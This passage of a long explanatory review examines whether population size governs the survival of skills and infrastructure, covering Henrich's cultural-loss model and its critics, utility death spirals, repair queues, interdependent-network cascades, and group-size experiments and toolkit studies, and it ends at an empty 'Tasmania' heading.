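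There is no critical population size in a society where everyone learns only from their parents. An outstanding net-maker then teaches only their own children, however many people live nearby, so average skill changes at the same rate in a village as in a country. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) simulated this and found no link between population size and skill. They argued that children in small-scale societies do learn mostly from their parents.

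Henrich had already considered a mixture, in which a fraction *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents. In his equation, the change per generation is *p* times as large and the threshold stays the same. But his equation holds only if children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, the best net-makers in each generation come almost entirely from the *pN* people who copied the expert. That group alone has to reach the critical number, so the threshold rises to about *N**/*p*. For the complex skill, the threshold is then 9,100 learners if half copy the best person, and 45,500 if one in ten does.

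Vaesen also tested a model by Powell, Shennan and Thomas in which children learn from a parent first and can then improve by copying a better adult. If children tend to choose the most skilled adults, larger populations sustain more difficult skills, but only up to a point. A population of 1,000 learners sustains skills hardly more difficult than 250 learners do. If children choose adults at random, size matters only in very small populations. If they copy whatever most people do, population size has no effect.

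Henrich and colleagues replied that people do not follow just one of these rules. They said the field studies their critics cited show children learning from parents first and then from more successful people, as Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters. People can also combine the rules. A young hunter might pick the three best hunters in the camp and do whatever most of them do. In laboratory tasks where some options clearly give better results than others, people copy success more often than they copy the majority. The two sides also argued over the archaeological and ethnographic data.

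The defenders seem to have the stronger argument about copying rules, because a threshold requires only that some learners look for experts. But if few learners do so, the threshold could be many times higher than Henrich's formula gives.

The effect of losing people also depends on the shape of the curve. Vaesen replaced Henrich's Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve, which has fewer extremely good performers, and still found a threshold, but the effect was weaker. If 5,000 learners can just maintain a skill and their number falls to 2,000, the average drops by 0.9 points a generation with the Gumbel distribution and by about 0.3 with an ordinary bell curve of equal variance. Henrich and colleagues reply that repeatedly picking the best performers tends to produce a Gumbel distribution, and that Bell found one among the Tongan weavers.

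Small populations can also lose skills by chance, even when nobody looks for the best teacher. Henrich and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Lehmann, Aoki and Feldman in which larger populations keep more skills even though people copy at random or from their parents. Suppose that 2 per cent of adults can build a canoe, and each young person learns from one adult chosen at random. With 50 young people, the chance that nobody learns to build canoes is 0.98 to the power 50, or 36 per cent. With 500, it is about 1 in 24,000. The risk falls steeply as the population grows, but there is no particular size at which the skill becomes safe.

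### Skills made of interlocking parts

Henrich treated a skill as complex if it is hard to copy. The economist Herbert Simon instead treated a thing as complex if its parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, built a model around Simon's idea and found that a large population often has no advantage.

In one model, a skill is a string of up to 50 steps, and a learner can do each step in one of two ways. The value of each step depends on how the learner does it and on how they do some of the other steps. Learners choose better teachers more often than worse ones, and have a small chance of getting each step wrong. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, about 40 per cent of learners get at least one step wrong. A mistake does little harm if the steps are independent. If each step affects 30 others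 on average, a single mistake changes the value of most of the steps, so the pupils of an excellent teacher may be no better than anyone else's.

In that case, 10,000 learners did no better than 10 after a hundred generations. Most of the advantage of a larger population returned when every learner could identify the single best teacher. It seems that a large population is likely to include an excellent performer, but learners may not be able to tell that person from the good ones.

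Henrich and colleagues object that the learners in this model make so many mistakes that they end up scattered almost at random, so no population of any size could develop intricate skills. This is a good objection because people do make intricate things. They must either copy more accurately than this or catch their mistakes before teaching anyone else, as a bow-maker does by trying again when a bow snaps. The model shows that extra learners cannot make up for bad copying, but it does not show that a small population could maintain an intricate technology.

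Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, discussed Henrich's model alongside other "how-possible" explanations, which show how something could have happened without proving that it did. The model's thresholds seem best regarded in the same way. They show that a critical population size can arise from the way people learn, but the figures of 616 and 4,550 are for two imaginary skills.

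### Practice, books and schools

Vaesen and colleagues also point out that how well people do something depends heavily on how much they practise. In Henrich's formula, more practice would mean a smaller α, the typical copying loss, and a small reduction in α can offset a large loss of learners. If the number of learners falls from 4,550 to 1,000, the complex skill survives if α falls by a sixth, from 9 to 7.5. Finding the time to practise could be difficult, since fewer people would have to keep up the same list of skills.

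People also wouldn't necessarily abandon a skill as they got worse at it. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets, then 90 after an epidemic kills some of its members. Henrich assumed that such a group would switch to something simpler, such as hand lines, but it has fewer people to feed, so it might keep using its nets.

Writing changes the model more than practice does. Henrich's learners can copy only living people, so when the best person dies, their successors have to start from whoever is next best. If a manual recorded everything the best net-maker knew, each generation could learn from it. Most readers would still fall short of the manual, but the standard would stay the same from one generation to the next. Average skill would no longer decline, so there would be no critical population size for keeping the skill, though more learners would still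 make improvements more likely.

No manual is that complete, as Stross's readers objected. Manuals leave out tacit knowledge, which experts can use but cannot fully explain. A welder may judge a weld by how the metal looks as it melts, and an apprentice learns this by standing next to the welder. Henrich and colleagues say that such know-how cannot simply be written down and shipped elsewhere, though skilled people can move. Because it still has to pass from person to person, Henrich's model could apply to this part of a modern skill. Objects can preserve some of this knowledge. Weavers in Tonga lost their technique after European contact and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered piece in a museum.

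If manuals reduced α from 9 to 6 and nothing else changed, the critical number of learners would drop from 4,550 to about 230. But a standard course also makes learners more alike. If it reduced β from 1 to two-thirds, α/β would be 9 again and the threshold would return to 4,550, though populations below it would lose skill a third more slowly. Vaesen notes that two skills can have the same ratio even if people copy one much more closely than the other. Courses that prevent bad work may also prevent some of the unusual work that leads to improvements, and it is unclear which effect is stronger in a real trade.

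Schools and firms also change who counts as a learner. An electrician in a town of 2,000 may have trained at a national college, from textbooks by the best people in the field, so the relevant *N* is the number of electricians in the country or the world. If the town shrinks, its residents may have trouble finding an electrician, but the skill is not in danger. A firm can also test what its workers make and keep careless workers from training others, which the society in Henrich's model cannot do.

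Specialisation reduces *N*, because only the people in a speciality learn its skills. But Vaesen and colleagues note that specialists can master harder tasks, since each of them has fewer to learn. By Henrich's formula, one of Stross's niches of 500 experts could sustain a ratio α/β of at most 6.8, slightly less than the simple skill requires. If the niche shrank to 50 experts, the limit would be 4.5. These limits would matter mainly in niches where most of the knowledge is tacit.

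The model also assumes that every generation meets the one before it. An industry that hires nobody for 25 years breaks this link even if the population stays the same, because its youngest experts are then close to retirement. In this way, a company can lose the ability to make a product even though it still has all the drawings.

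## Models of infrastructure with too few users or repairers

A town can lose its infrastructure even if it keeps all its skills, because too few people may be left to pay for it or repair it. Economists, engineers and physicists have modelled how this might happen. In some models, a shrinking number of users share a fixed cost. In others, faults arrive faster than crews can repair them. Still others cover networks, such as power and communications, that need each other to work. All these models can have a threshold, but none of the thresholds is simply a number of residents.

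### Sharing a fixed bill

As an illustrative example, take a water company that spends 2 million a year on its plant and pipes however many people use them, plus 100 a year on each user. To break even with *N* users, it has to charge each of them

100 + 2,000,000/*N*

Suppose a company has a fixed cost of 2,000,000 plus 100 per user. To cover its costs, it must charge each user 200 with 20,000 users and 300 with 10,000. If nobody will pay more than 500, each user can contribute at most 400 towards the fixed cost, so the company needs at least 2,000,000/400 = 5,000 users to break even.

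This threshold is exact, but it depends partly on policy. If the government pays 1 million of the fixed cost, the company needs only 2,500 users, and if the government pays all of it, there is no minimum. The minimum would also be 2,500 if users were willing to pay up to 900, so a rich town could keep a service that a poor town of the same size would lose. The company could lower the fixed cost by closing part of its network, but this is difficult if the empty houses are scattered, because every street still needs a pipe.

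### When higher charges drive users away

In this example nobody leaves until the charge reaches 500, and then everybody does. In practice some people would give up the service at 250 and others only at 450. Each departure raises the charge for those who stay, so more of them leave. The electricity industry calls this a death spiral. Costello and Hemphill (2014) define it as the case where a utility can't cover its total costs by raising its price, because sales fall too much.

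Whether the spiral settles or runs away depends on the loop gain *g*, the size of each round of departures relative to the one before. Suppose that a charge 1 per cent higher makes *s* per cent of users leave. Losing 1 per cent of users adds 1 per cent to the fixed cost per user, so

*g* = *s* × (fixed cost per user / total charge)

With 10,000 users, the fixed cost is 200 of the 300 that each user pays. If *s* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2, and 100 departures eventually become 125. At this size, the loss of users runs away only if *s* is above 1.5. With any number of users, the fixed part is less than the whole charge, so the loss can run away only if *s* is greater than 1, meaning that users leave so readily that a higher charge brings in less money.

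Few households would move to another town because their water bill rose by a tenth, so *s* is probably far below 1 for water at ordinary prices. Electricity customers can more easily buy less from the utility, since they can put solar panels on the roof. *Can Adoption of Rooftop Solar PV Panels Trigger a Utility Death Spiral*, a 2016 paper, explains that US regulators traditionally make utilities recover most of their fixed costs through the price of each unit sold. A household with panels buys fewer units and so pays less towards fixed costs such as the wires, and the utility may raise the price for everyone else.

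A second illustrative example shows what a runaway might look like. Suppose the most that each household will pay for water is spread evenly between 100 and 500. The company breaks even at these points:

| Households in the town | Users | Charge per user |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 23,700 | 185 |
| 25,000 | 18,100 | 211 |
| 21,000 | 12,800 | 256 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 19,000 | none | no charge covers the costs |

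At 20,000 households the gain reaches 1, so this is a tipping point. If the town shrinks to 19,000 households and the company raises its charge every year to cover its costs, the number of users falls to 9,500, then 9,000, 8,400, 7,750, 6,750 and 4,900, and reaches zero in the seventh year. About half of the loss comes in that last year.

The model also has hysteresis. If the town grows back to 21,000 households after the company has closed, a new company would need to sign up about 8,200 of them at once. With fewer, the charge would be so high that users would start to leave again.

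The company could avoid much of this by charging households different amounts. If each household paid the most it was willing to pay, the average would be 300, and 10,000 households would be enough. This would halve the critical size without changing the pipes, the plant or the people. Paying for water out of taxes that rise with income comes close to this kind of pricing.

Models of real electricity tariffs reach similar conclusions. According to *Killing death spiral softly with a small connection charge*, a tariff that charges only for the units a customer buys always leads to a death spiral once the utility's fixed cost passes a certain level. The remedy in the title is a small charge for being connected, which customers can't avoid by buying less power. It would do little for a shrinking town, since people who move away stop paying it too.

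A spiral also takes a long time to develop in some of these models. *How Might Consumer Choice Precipitate an Electricity Death Spiral?* simulates a small American town in which solar panels reduce demand and electric cars raise it. The first signs of a spiral could appear by 2058 in the simulation, but this is far from likely. Costello and Hemphill think predictions of a spiral assume utilities will do nothing, when they are more likely to work out new prices with their regulators.

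Population loss may reinforce itself more strongly through a town's finances than through its water bills. In *We, the (Fewer) People!*, Sciubba, Edel and Dearden describe how a smaller population brings in less tax, which leaves less money for the schools and other services that keep a place attractive. Young families then leave, and fewer children grow up there. The essay doesn't estimate how strong this feedback is, and it says that depopulation in itself isn't a crisis.

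### Cheap houses slow the decline

*Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2005) argues that cities shrink much more slowly than they grow because houses remain when people leave. A growing city can build houses quickly at roughly constant cost. A city that loses its main employer still has all its houses, so their prices fall until people find it worthwhile to live there.

Lower rents can offset higher charges. If the water charge rises by 200 a year and the rent falls by 200, a tenant is no worse off, and the landlord bears the loss because the house can't be moved to a better town. In the first water example, tenants who would have left when the charge passed 500 would then stay until it passed 700. The minimum number of users would fall from 5,000 to about 3,300.

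Glaeser and Gyourko tested their theory on 321 American cities that had at least 30,000 residents in 1970, using census figures up to 2000. In shrinking cities, each extra percentage point of population lost in a decade was associated with a further 1.8-point fall in house prices. In growing cities, each extra point of growth was associated with a rise of only 0.23 points. Las Vegas grew by 61.6 per cent in the 1990s, while Hartford, which shrank the most among cities of more than 100,000, lost 13.9 per cent.

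Decline was also more persistent than growth. A shrinking city that lost one percentage point more than another in one decade tended to lose one point more in the next. Among growing cities, a one-point difference in growth tended to be followed by a difference of less than half a point.

A long, steady decline in the census figures isn't evidence that a town has passed a tipping point. The decline could look like a loop gain of 1, with each round of losses causing another of the same size, but Glaeser and Gyourko's model produces lasting decline with no such loop. Suppose a city loses an industry, and a fifth of its houses are no longer worth rebuilding. If a tenth of all houses wear out each decade, the city loses about 2 per cent of its people in the first decade, nearly as many in the next, and so on for generations. The original shock causes all of these losses.

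Cheap housing protects residents only up to a point, because rents can't fall below zero for long. In a village where houses are already almost worthless, residents bear any further rise in charges. The cities in the study were also much bigger than the places where a water plant might run short of users, so the results may not apply to small towns.

Glaeser and Gyourko found that among shrinking cities, those that lost the most people had the weakest growth in the share of residents with a degree. In their model, low rents are less likely to keep skilled workers, who care more about good jobs and pleasant surroundings. A town could therefore keep most of its paying users while losing its engineers.

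### Too few repair crews

For another illustrative example, suppose that a network has 1,000 faults a year and each crew can repair 50. Twenty crews could just keep up if the faults came at regular intervals. But faults come at random, and a crew that has nothing to do in a quiet week can't use that time to fix next week's faults in advance. The simplest formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats all the crews as one team that takes one job at a time. With *c* crews, the average number of unfinished jobs is

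20/(*c* − 20)

| Crews | Average backlog | Average time to fix a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 jobs | 1.5 days |
| 22 | 10 jobs | 3.7 days |
| 21 | 20 jobs | 7.3 days |
| 19 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

If each crew works on its own job, the backlogs are different, but there must still be more than 20 crews.

The limit is sharp, but service worsens slowly below it. With 19 crews, the backlog grows by about 50 jobs a year, so after ten years it reaches 500 jobs and the wait is about six months. If the town then hires six more crews, they clear the backlog in two years.

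The critical population depends on the ratio of workers to assets. Suppose a town has one crew for every 1,000 residents and shrinks from 40,000 people to 20,000. If it keeps all its pipes, it has reached the critical population. If it closes half of them and the number of faults falls to 500, ten crews can almost keep up, and the critical population falls to 10,000. Hiring twice as many crews per resident would have the same effect. If the town keeps all its pipes and faults rise by 2 per cent a year, it will need 25 crews rather than 20 after ten years, even if nobody leaves.

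Population size itself has some effect, because a small place has fewer faults to average out. A town with 100 faults a year and three crews has the same ratio of faults to crews as a region with 1,000 faults and 30 crews. By the formula, both have a backlog of two jobs, but a repair takes about a week in the town and less than a day in the region. Small towns can avoid this by sharing crews.

A backlog of repairs is harder to reverse if unrepaired faults cause new ones, as when a leaking pipe washes away the ground under a road. Suppose a town has 1,000 new faults a year, and each unrepaired fault causes one more every two years. The town's 22 crews can make 1,100 repairs a year, and the backlog is normally about ten jobs. Then a storm raises it to 300. These cause another 150 faults a year, for a total of 1,150, so the backlog grows and the crews never catch up. They would have caught up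 if the storm had left fewer than 200 jobs. The town now needs at least 24 crews to recover, though 22 were enough before the storm. It may only need to borrow the extra crews from a neighbour for a while, but an isolated town couldn't do that.

Some faults have the opposite effect. A pumping station that has broken down can't break down again until somebody repairs it. If there are 1,000 stations, each working station fails once a year, and each crew can make 50 repairs a year, then 15 crews can keep 750 stations running and 10 crews can keep 500 running. The system scales back as it loses crews, but there is no number of crews at which it collapses.

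### Networks that need each other

This decline is gradual only if the stations are independent of one another. Power stations need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models what happens when two such networks lose some of their parts.

Each network in the model consists of randomly linked nodes, such as stations or computers. Every node is paired with one in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the largest surviving cluster of its own network. When a station fails, its partner computer fails too. This may cut off other computers, whose partner stations then fail, and so on.

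If the nodes have four links on average, a single network's large cluster shrinks gradually as nodes are lost and disappears when 75 per cent of them are gone. Two networks that depend on each other fail when about 39 per cent of the nodes are gone. At that point, the share of all the original nodes still working drops suddenly from about 31 per cent to zero. For an average of *k* links per node, the share of nodes that must survive is 1/*k* for one network and 2.4554/*k* for two.

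Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, found a simpler way to derive the result. Let *z* be the average number of links that a surviving node has to other survivors, and let *S* be the share of survivors in the large cluster. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the cluster is e^(−*zS*). For a single network this gives

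*S* = 1 − e^(−*zS*)

In two networks a node needs a link to the cluster in both, so the chance is squared:

*S* = (1 − e^(−*zS*))²

The square makes the failure sudden. When *z* = 3, a cluster with only 1 per cent of the survivors can grow in a single network, because about 3 per cent of nodes have a link to it. In two networks it falls apart, because fewer than 0.1 per cent of nodes have a link to it in both. A cluster with 80 per cent of the survivors can hold together, because about 83 per cent of nodes have both links. Small clusters therefore fail even where large ones can survive, as small animal populations do under a strong Allee effect. Once *z* falls below 2.4554, no cluster can survive.

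The repair example can be combined with this model. Suppose that 1,000 stations have four links each on average, every station depends on a computer in a similar network, and idle stations wear out as fast as running ones. The repair crews decide how many stations are in working order, and the equation gives the number that also have both connections:

| Crews | Stations in working order | Stations that can run |
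|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 957 |
| 16 | 800 | 709 |
| 14 | 700 | 558 |
| 13 | 650 | 460 |
| 12 | 600 | 0 |

Losing seven crews halves the service, and losing an eighth ends it. With 12 crews, failures spread back and forth in rounds, and the number of stations still running falls from 600 to 527, 434, 391, 363 and 343. Only 14 to 20 stations fail in each of the next six rounds, so the cascade seems to be dying out, but then the number still running drops to 221, 183, 113 and zero. In a network of only 1,000 stations, chance would blur the threshold by a percentage point or two.

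Collapse comes with even less warning when more networks depend on each other. The same equation with a cube in place of the square describes three networks. They fail after losing about 23 per cent of their nodes, when 48 per cent are still working. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that collapse becomes harder to anticipate as the number of fully coupled systems grows.

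Well-connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues point out that a hub in one network may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other, and the hub fails when that node is cut off.

### Partial dependence, backups and distance

The model assumes that every node depends on one particular node in the other network and has no alternative. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) dropped this assumption in *Interdependent networks*, since some stations in real systems can run without outside control. They found that the networks decline gradually instead of collapsing suddenly when few enough nodes are dependent. Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012) calculate in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* that, with four links per node, the decline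 is gradual if less than half of the nodes are dependent. If a fifth are dependent in that case, both networks fail only after each has lost 69 per cent of its nodes.

Having several suppliers helps in a similar way. *Multilayer Networks* (2013) describes a version of the model in which a node fails only when all its suppliers have failed. If half of all suppliers are down at random, a node with one supplier has a 50 per cent chance of losing its supply, and a node with three has a 12.5 per cent chance. This assumes that suppliers fail independently, which they wouldn't if the same storm hit all of them.

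Researchers have disagreed about whether geography makes interdependent networks fail gradually or suddenly. Power lines and pipes mostly connect places that are near each other, so physicists represent them with square grids. In *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* (2011), Son, Grassberger and Paczuski simulated two grids with different links missing and found that they failed even more gradually than a single grid. Bashan and colleagues found instead that grids collapse suddenly, however few of their nodes are dependent. A single grid in their model fails after losing 41 per cent of its nodes, but two fully dependent grids fail when each has lost only 17 per cent.

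The two results differ because of the distance between a node and the one it depends on. In the simulations by Son and colleagues, the two nodes are in the same place, so a failure in one grid damages the other where it is already damaged. In those by Bashan and colleagues, the two nodes are at random places, so a local failure can cause damage anywhere. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) varied the distance and found gradual failure when the nodes were close and sudden failure once they could be eight grid steps apart. A town whose pumps depend on the nearest substation should therefore be safer from this kind of collapse than one whose pumps depend on a control room at the other end of the country.

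How suddenly a network fails also depends on the layout of its links. Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, showed that two interdependent networks fail gradually if the links they share are strong enough to hold the system together. He tested pairs of American airlines using their domestic flights in January 2014, counting an airport as working only if it was connected through both airlines. The pairs failed suddenly, but the drop was smaller than for random networks because the major airports had connections on both airlines. He concluded that real networks may be less fragile than people had thought. Airlines are a weak test of this, though, since an airport doesn't close when one airline stops flying there.

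### A laboratory test and a realistic power grid

The theory had no physical test for more than a decade, until Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) reported one in *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*. They used two thin films of indium oxide, a material that carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. When they warmed and cooled each film alone, its resistance changed smoothly and reversibly. They then stacked the films, separated by a layer that conducted heat but not electricity. With a strong enough current, a spot that lost its superconductivity heated the matching spot in the other film, which could make more spots lose theirs. The resistance of both films now changed abruptly.

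The films also showed hysteresis. Because the hot spots kept each other warm, the films had to be cooled below the temperature at which they had stopped superconducting before they would superconduct again. In simulations of the same films just above the critical temperature, the resistance stayed almost constant for a long time before the sudden change, much like the slow middle rounds of the cascade among the 1,000 stations.

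The experiment confirms that mutual dependence can turn a gradual failure into a sudden one in a real material. It doesn't show that power grids behave this way, because stations, unlike spots on a film, can have batteries and operators.

*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) tests whether the simple theory holds for electricity, using a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid. When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail hundreds of miles away. The researchers added a communication network that let a control centre see overloads and reduce supply or demand before more lines failed. They then removed 5 per cent of the nodes at random and varied the share of nodes connected to the communication network.

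In the simple model, any dependence between the networks made things worse. In the more realistic model, the grid was safest when every node had a communication link, even if a loss of power could knock the link out. The links did more good by stopping cascades than harm by spreading them. Adding links was harmful only in an extreme version, in which a station shut down as soon as its link failed, and engineers try to avoid designs like this.

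Whether a grid stays out of the extreme case may depend partly on having workers to replace backup batteries and to take over by hand when the remote-control link fails at a station that can't run by itself. A utility that relies on remote control because it can't find enough local staff could save money for years but lose that protection. Its critical number of workers would then be the number it needs when the links fail, which could be much larger than the number it needs on an ordinary day.

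## Experiments and field comparisons on group size and technology

Henrich's formula predicts that a large group of learners will keep a difficult skill that a small group would lose. Researchers have tested this by having students make things in groups of different sizes, by comparing the toolkits of large and small traditional societies, and by studying islands that rising seas cut off from the mainland. The skills in these tests are far simpler than running a water plant, but the tests are the most direct evidence on whether technology depends on population size.

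### Students with nets, knots and paper planes

According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students in 2013 to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make an arrowhead, which was simple and earned little, and a fishing net, which was complicated but earned more if made correctly. They could then choose a group member's tool to learn from, knowing how well each had scored. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one, though "permanently" here means until the end of the game. Derex's team did not later enlarge the small groups to see whether the net would come back, so the experiment did not test for hysteresis.

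In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. The result of such a comparison can depend on how the researchers score a group. The best of 16 attempts will usually beat the best of two even if nobody has learned anything, so comparing best scores favours large groups, while comparing averages does not.

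Also in 2013, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues published an experiment with chains of learners, in which each "generation" learned from the previous one how to edit images and tie knots. A generation was either one person, who learned from the one before, or five people, who could each learn from any of the previous five. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of the field, describes markedly more progress in the chains with five models. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, found a similar effect with jigsaw puzzles. Successive generations placed more pieces when participants saw three half-finished puzzles from the previous generation, but not when they saw only one.

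These results support a link between numbers and skill, but they can't locate a threshold. Researchers who tested only one and five models couldn't tell a steady improvement from a sudden jump at three.

Experiments with paper planes gave a different result. Caldwell and Millen (2010) found that planes improved no faster when people could study more earlier planes, but everyone had the same total time, so people with more planes had less time for each. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, gave 543 students equal time per plane. In most chains, each student studied every plane from the previous generation (one, two or four planes) and then built one. Other students worked alone and built eight planes in a row.

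| Planes available to study | Change in flight distance between the first and eighth generations |
|---|---|
| Only the student's own last plane | +1.38 metres |
| One | +1.21 metres |
| Two | +0.22 metres |
| Four | −0.23 metres |

The changes with two and four planes were too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the larger groups had the advantages the theory predicts. Their planes varied more, and in the first generation, before anyone had copied anything, the best plane in a larger group tended to fly further.

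To see why this didn't help, Fay and colleagues had a judge rate the similarity of 1,449 pairs of photographs of planes from successive generations. Students in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but the more planes they had studied, the less accurately they copied overall. This is probably because people can hold only about four pieces of information in mind at once, and a plane's shape, flight distance and folding method already make three. The planes in larger groups also had more folds, which may have made them harder to copy.

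In the experiments by Derex and Muthukrishna, students knew the scores and could look only at the best work, whereas Fay's students had to look at everything. J. P. Martens objected in a letter that people outside the laboratory choose whom to learn from, for instance by prestige, so conditions in which larger populations do better are probably common. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues called this plausible but said they had excluded such cues to isolate the effect of group size. They suggested that writing, or learning from one person at a time, could also prevent overload, and they left open whether larger populations have any advantage. An apprentice electrician works mostly with one qualified electrician and a manual, so this kind of overload is probably not a big problem in skilled trades.

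How people are connected matters as well as how many there are. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and learning bots make virtual objects, and the most complex objects came from large groups whose members were only partly connected. In 2016 they compared groups of six people developing a virtual remedy. When all six could see each other's work, they copied whoever was ahead and ended up pursuing the same idea. Groups divided into pairs that only occasionally exchanged members kept several ideas going and combined them into remedies that the fully connected groups never found.

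This advantage may not be general. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* revisited such experiments with simulations and found that the best network in some conditions could be the worst in others, and that chance affected the outcome as much as the network did. *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, a 2019 simulation, found a clear threshold. When people have few contacts, they know many skills but none of them well. Once the average person has about five contacts, proficiency jumps, though the variety of skills falls. Because the threshold is in contacts per person, a village could be above it and a city below it.

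### Toolkits of farmers and hunter-gatherers

The best-known field comparison is Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's 2010 study of traditional fishing tools in ten island societies of Oceania. Larger societies generally had more kinds of tool and more parts per tool. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. If the number of kinds grows as a fixed power of population, the exponent calculated from these two cases is about 0.3, so a society with half as many people would have about a fifth fewer kinds of tool. The fit is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds.

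Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied a larger and more varied sample of 40 farming and herding societies on several continents. They counted every tool that people used to get, process or store food, and the distinct parts of those tools. Population explained 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in the number of parts. It remained the only significant factor when the researchers added rainfall and temperature as measures of the risk of running out of food.

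Most of the variation therefore has other causes, but the number of tools does seem to rise with population. Collard and colleagues fitted straight lines to population and tools on logarithmic scales, which assumes that each halving of the population goes with the same proportional loss of tools, whether from two million people to one million or from 2,000 to 1,000. A critical population size would show up as a step or a bend, and they did not test for one.

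The comparison also covers different societies, each at one time, so it doesn't show what happens when a population shrinks. If Hawaii's population had fallen to the size of Malekula's, its people might have ended up with 13 kinds of tool, or they might have kept most of the 71 for centuries because they already knew how to make them.

Collard and other colleagues had earlier compared 20 hunter-gatherer groups and found that temperature and plant growth predicted their toolkits, but population did not. Even a small group may need more specialised tools if it faces a high risk of going hungry. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, a 2023 simulation paper, describes the link between population and toolkits as highly debated and notes evidence that population predicts toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

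Collard and colleagues offered three possible reasons for the difference. Farming may make toolkits more sensitive to population, or hunter-gatherers may share information better. The third possibility is that population affects toolkits only above a threshold of roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier study. Many of the farming societies were much bigger than that.

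This would be an odd threshold for collapse, because a society shrinking from a million people would lose tools only until it reached about 12,000, after which further population loss would make no difference. But seven of Kline and Boyd's ten societies were below 12,000, and among those seven the larger ones tended to have more tools.

### Counting residents or connected people

Vaesen and colleagues reviewed the field evidence in 2016. They accepted only studies that tested population alongside at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Two of these, the Oceanian study and a study of 45 food-producing groups, supported an effect of population, and the other six did not. The reviewers doubted even the two positive results, because larger societies usually have more specialists, who could improve technology even if the number of learners made no difference.

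Henrich and colleagues objected to the count, saying that several of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that one contained no test at all. They cited eight studies that Vaesen's team had left out, including work on languages and cities. In Polynesia, for example, larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. They also argued that people specialise because there is too much for one person to learn, so specialisation is partly a result of accumulated skill.

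Their main objection was that the negative studies had used census figures for small neighbouring communities, whereas the theory concerns the effective population, meaning everyone who shares know-how. Nine Shoshone groups in the western United States appeared in the data as separate, isolated populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, formed alliances and met for yearly rituals. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California also counted as separate, although they shared a currency of shells from British Columbia. Comparing the number of tools in different American cities would be a similar mistake, since cities don't rely only on their own residents to invent the tools they use.

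The census figures were also poor. Henrich and colleagues compared the figures for 15 groups with another researcher's estimates, and only one matched. The source used in most of the negative studies put the Wappo at 1,170 people, while the other researcher estimated 4,600. For the Mono Lake Paiute, the figures were 170 and 7,032, and a third researcher estimated 3,640. Random errors this large flatten any measured slope between population size and technology, so the studies could easily miss a real effect.

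Collard and colleagues could partly answer this, because their 40 food-producing societies also had only ethnographers' rough population estimates and still showed a clear effect. Henrich and colleagues replied that those societies were different. Many were islands or distinct peoples with their own language and territory, so a census came closer to counting the people who learned from one another. Their populations also ranged from the low thousands to tens of millions.

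Henrich's side seems to be right on this point, and the negative results for hunter-gatherers are not very informative. But this argument makes the theory hard to test. If we assume that any small group with a rich toolkit had outside contact, no toolkit could count against the theory. A fair test would measure contact separately, for instance from marriages or traded stone, before counting the tools.

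*Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* (2023) simulates camps in Central Africa and shows how the link between the number of camps and the complexity of their skills can depend on contact between them. When camps innovated quickly, the correlation was 0.27 if they rarely learned from each other, 0.43 at a medium rate and 0.47 if they learned readily. The paper's conclusion that contact makes numbers matter less doesn't fit these three figures, though the simulation also ran other settings. The simulation has one built-in threshold, 18 people. A camp that falls below it joins another within 50 kilometres, or dies out if there is none. The programmers chose 18 partly because it produced the most cultural diversity, so it isn't evidence that real camps fail at that size.

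Archaeologists have also looked for a threshold in the distant past. Powell, Shennan and Thomas used genetic data to estimate when each region of the world reached the population density Europe had at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, when finer tools and ornaments became common there. If a critical density was responsible, similar objects should appear elsewhere at about the same density. Vaesen and colleagues replied that, according to newer genetic estimates, the change came in Africa while populations were shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. Because the estimates have changed this much, they can neither support a threshold nor rule one out.

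### Tasmania

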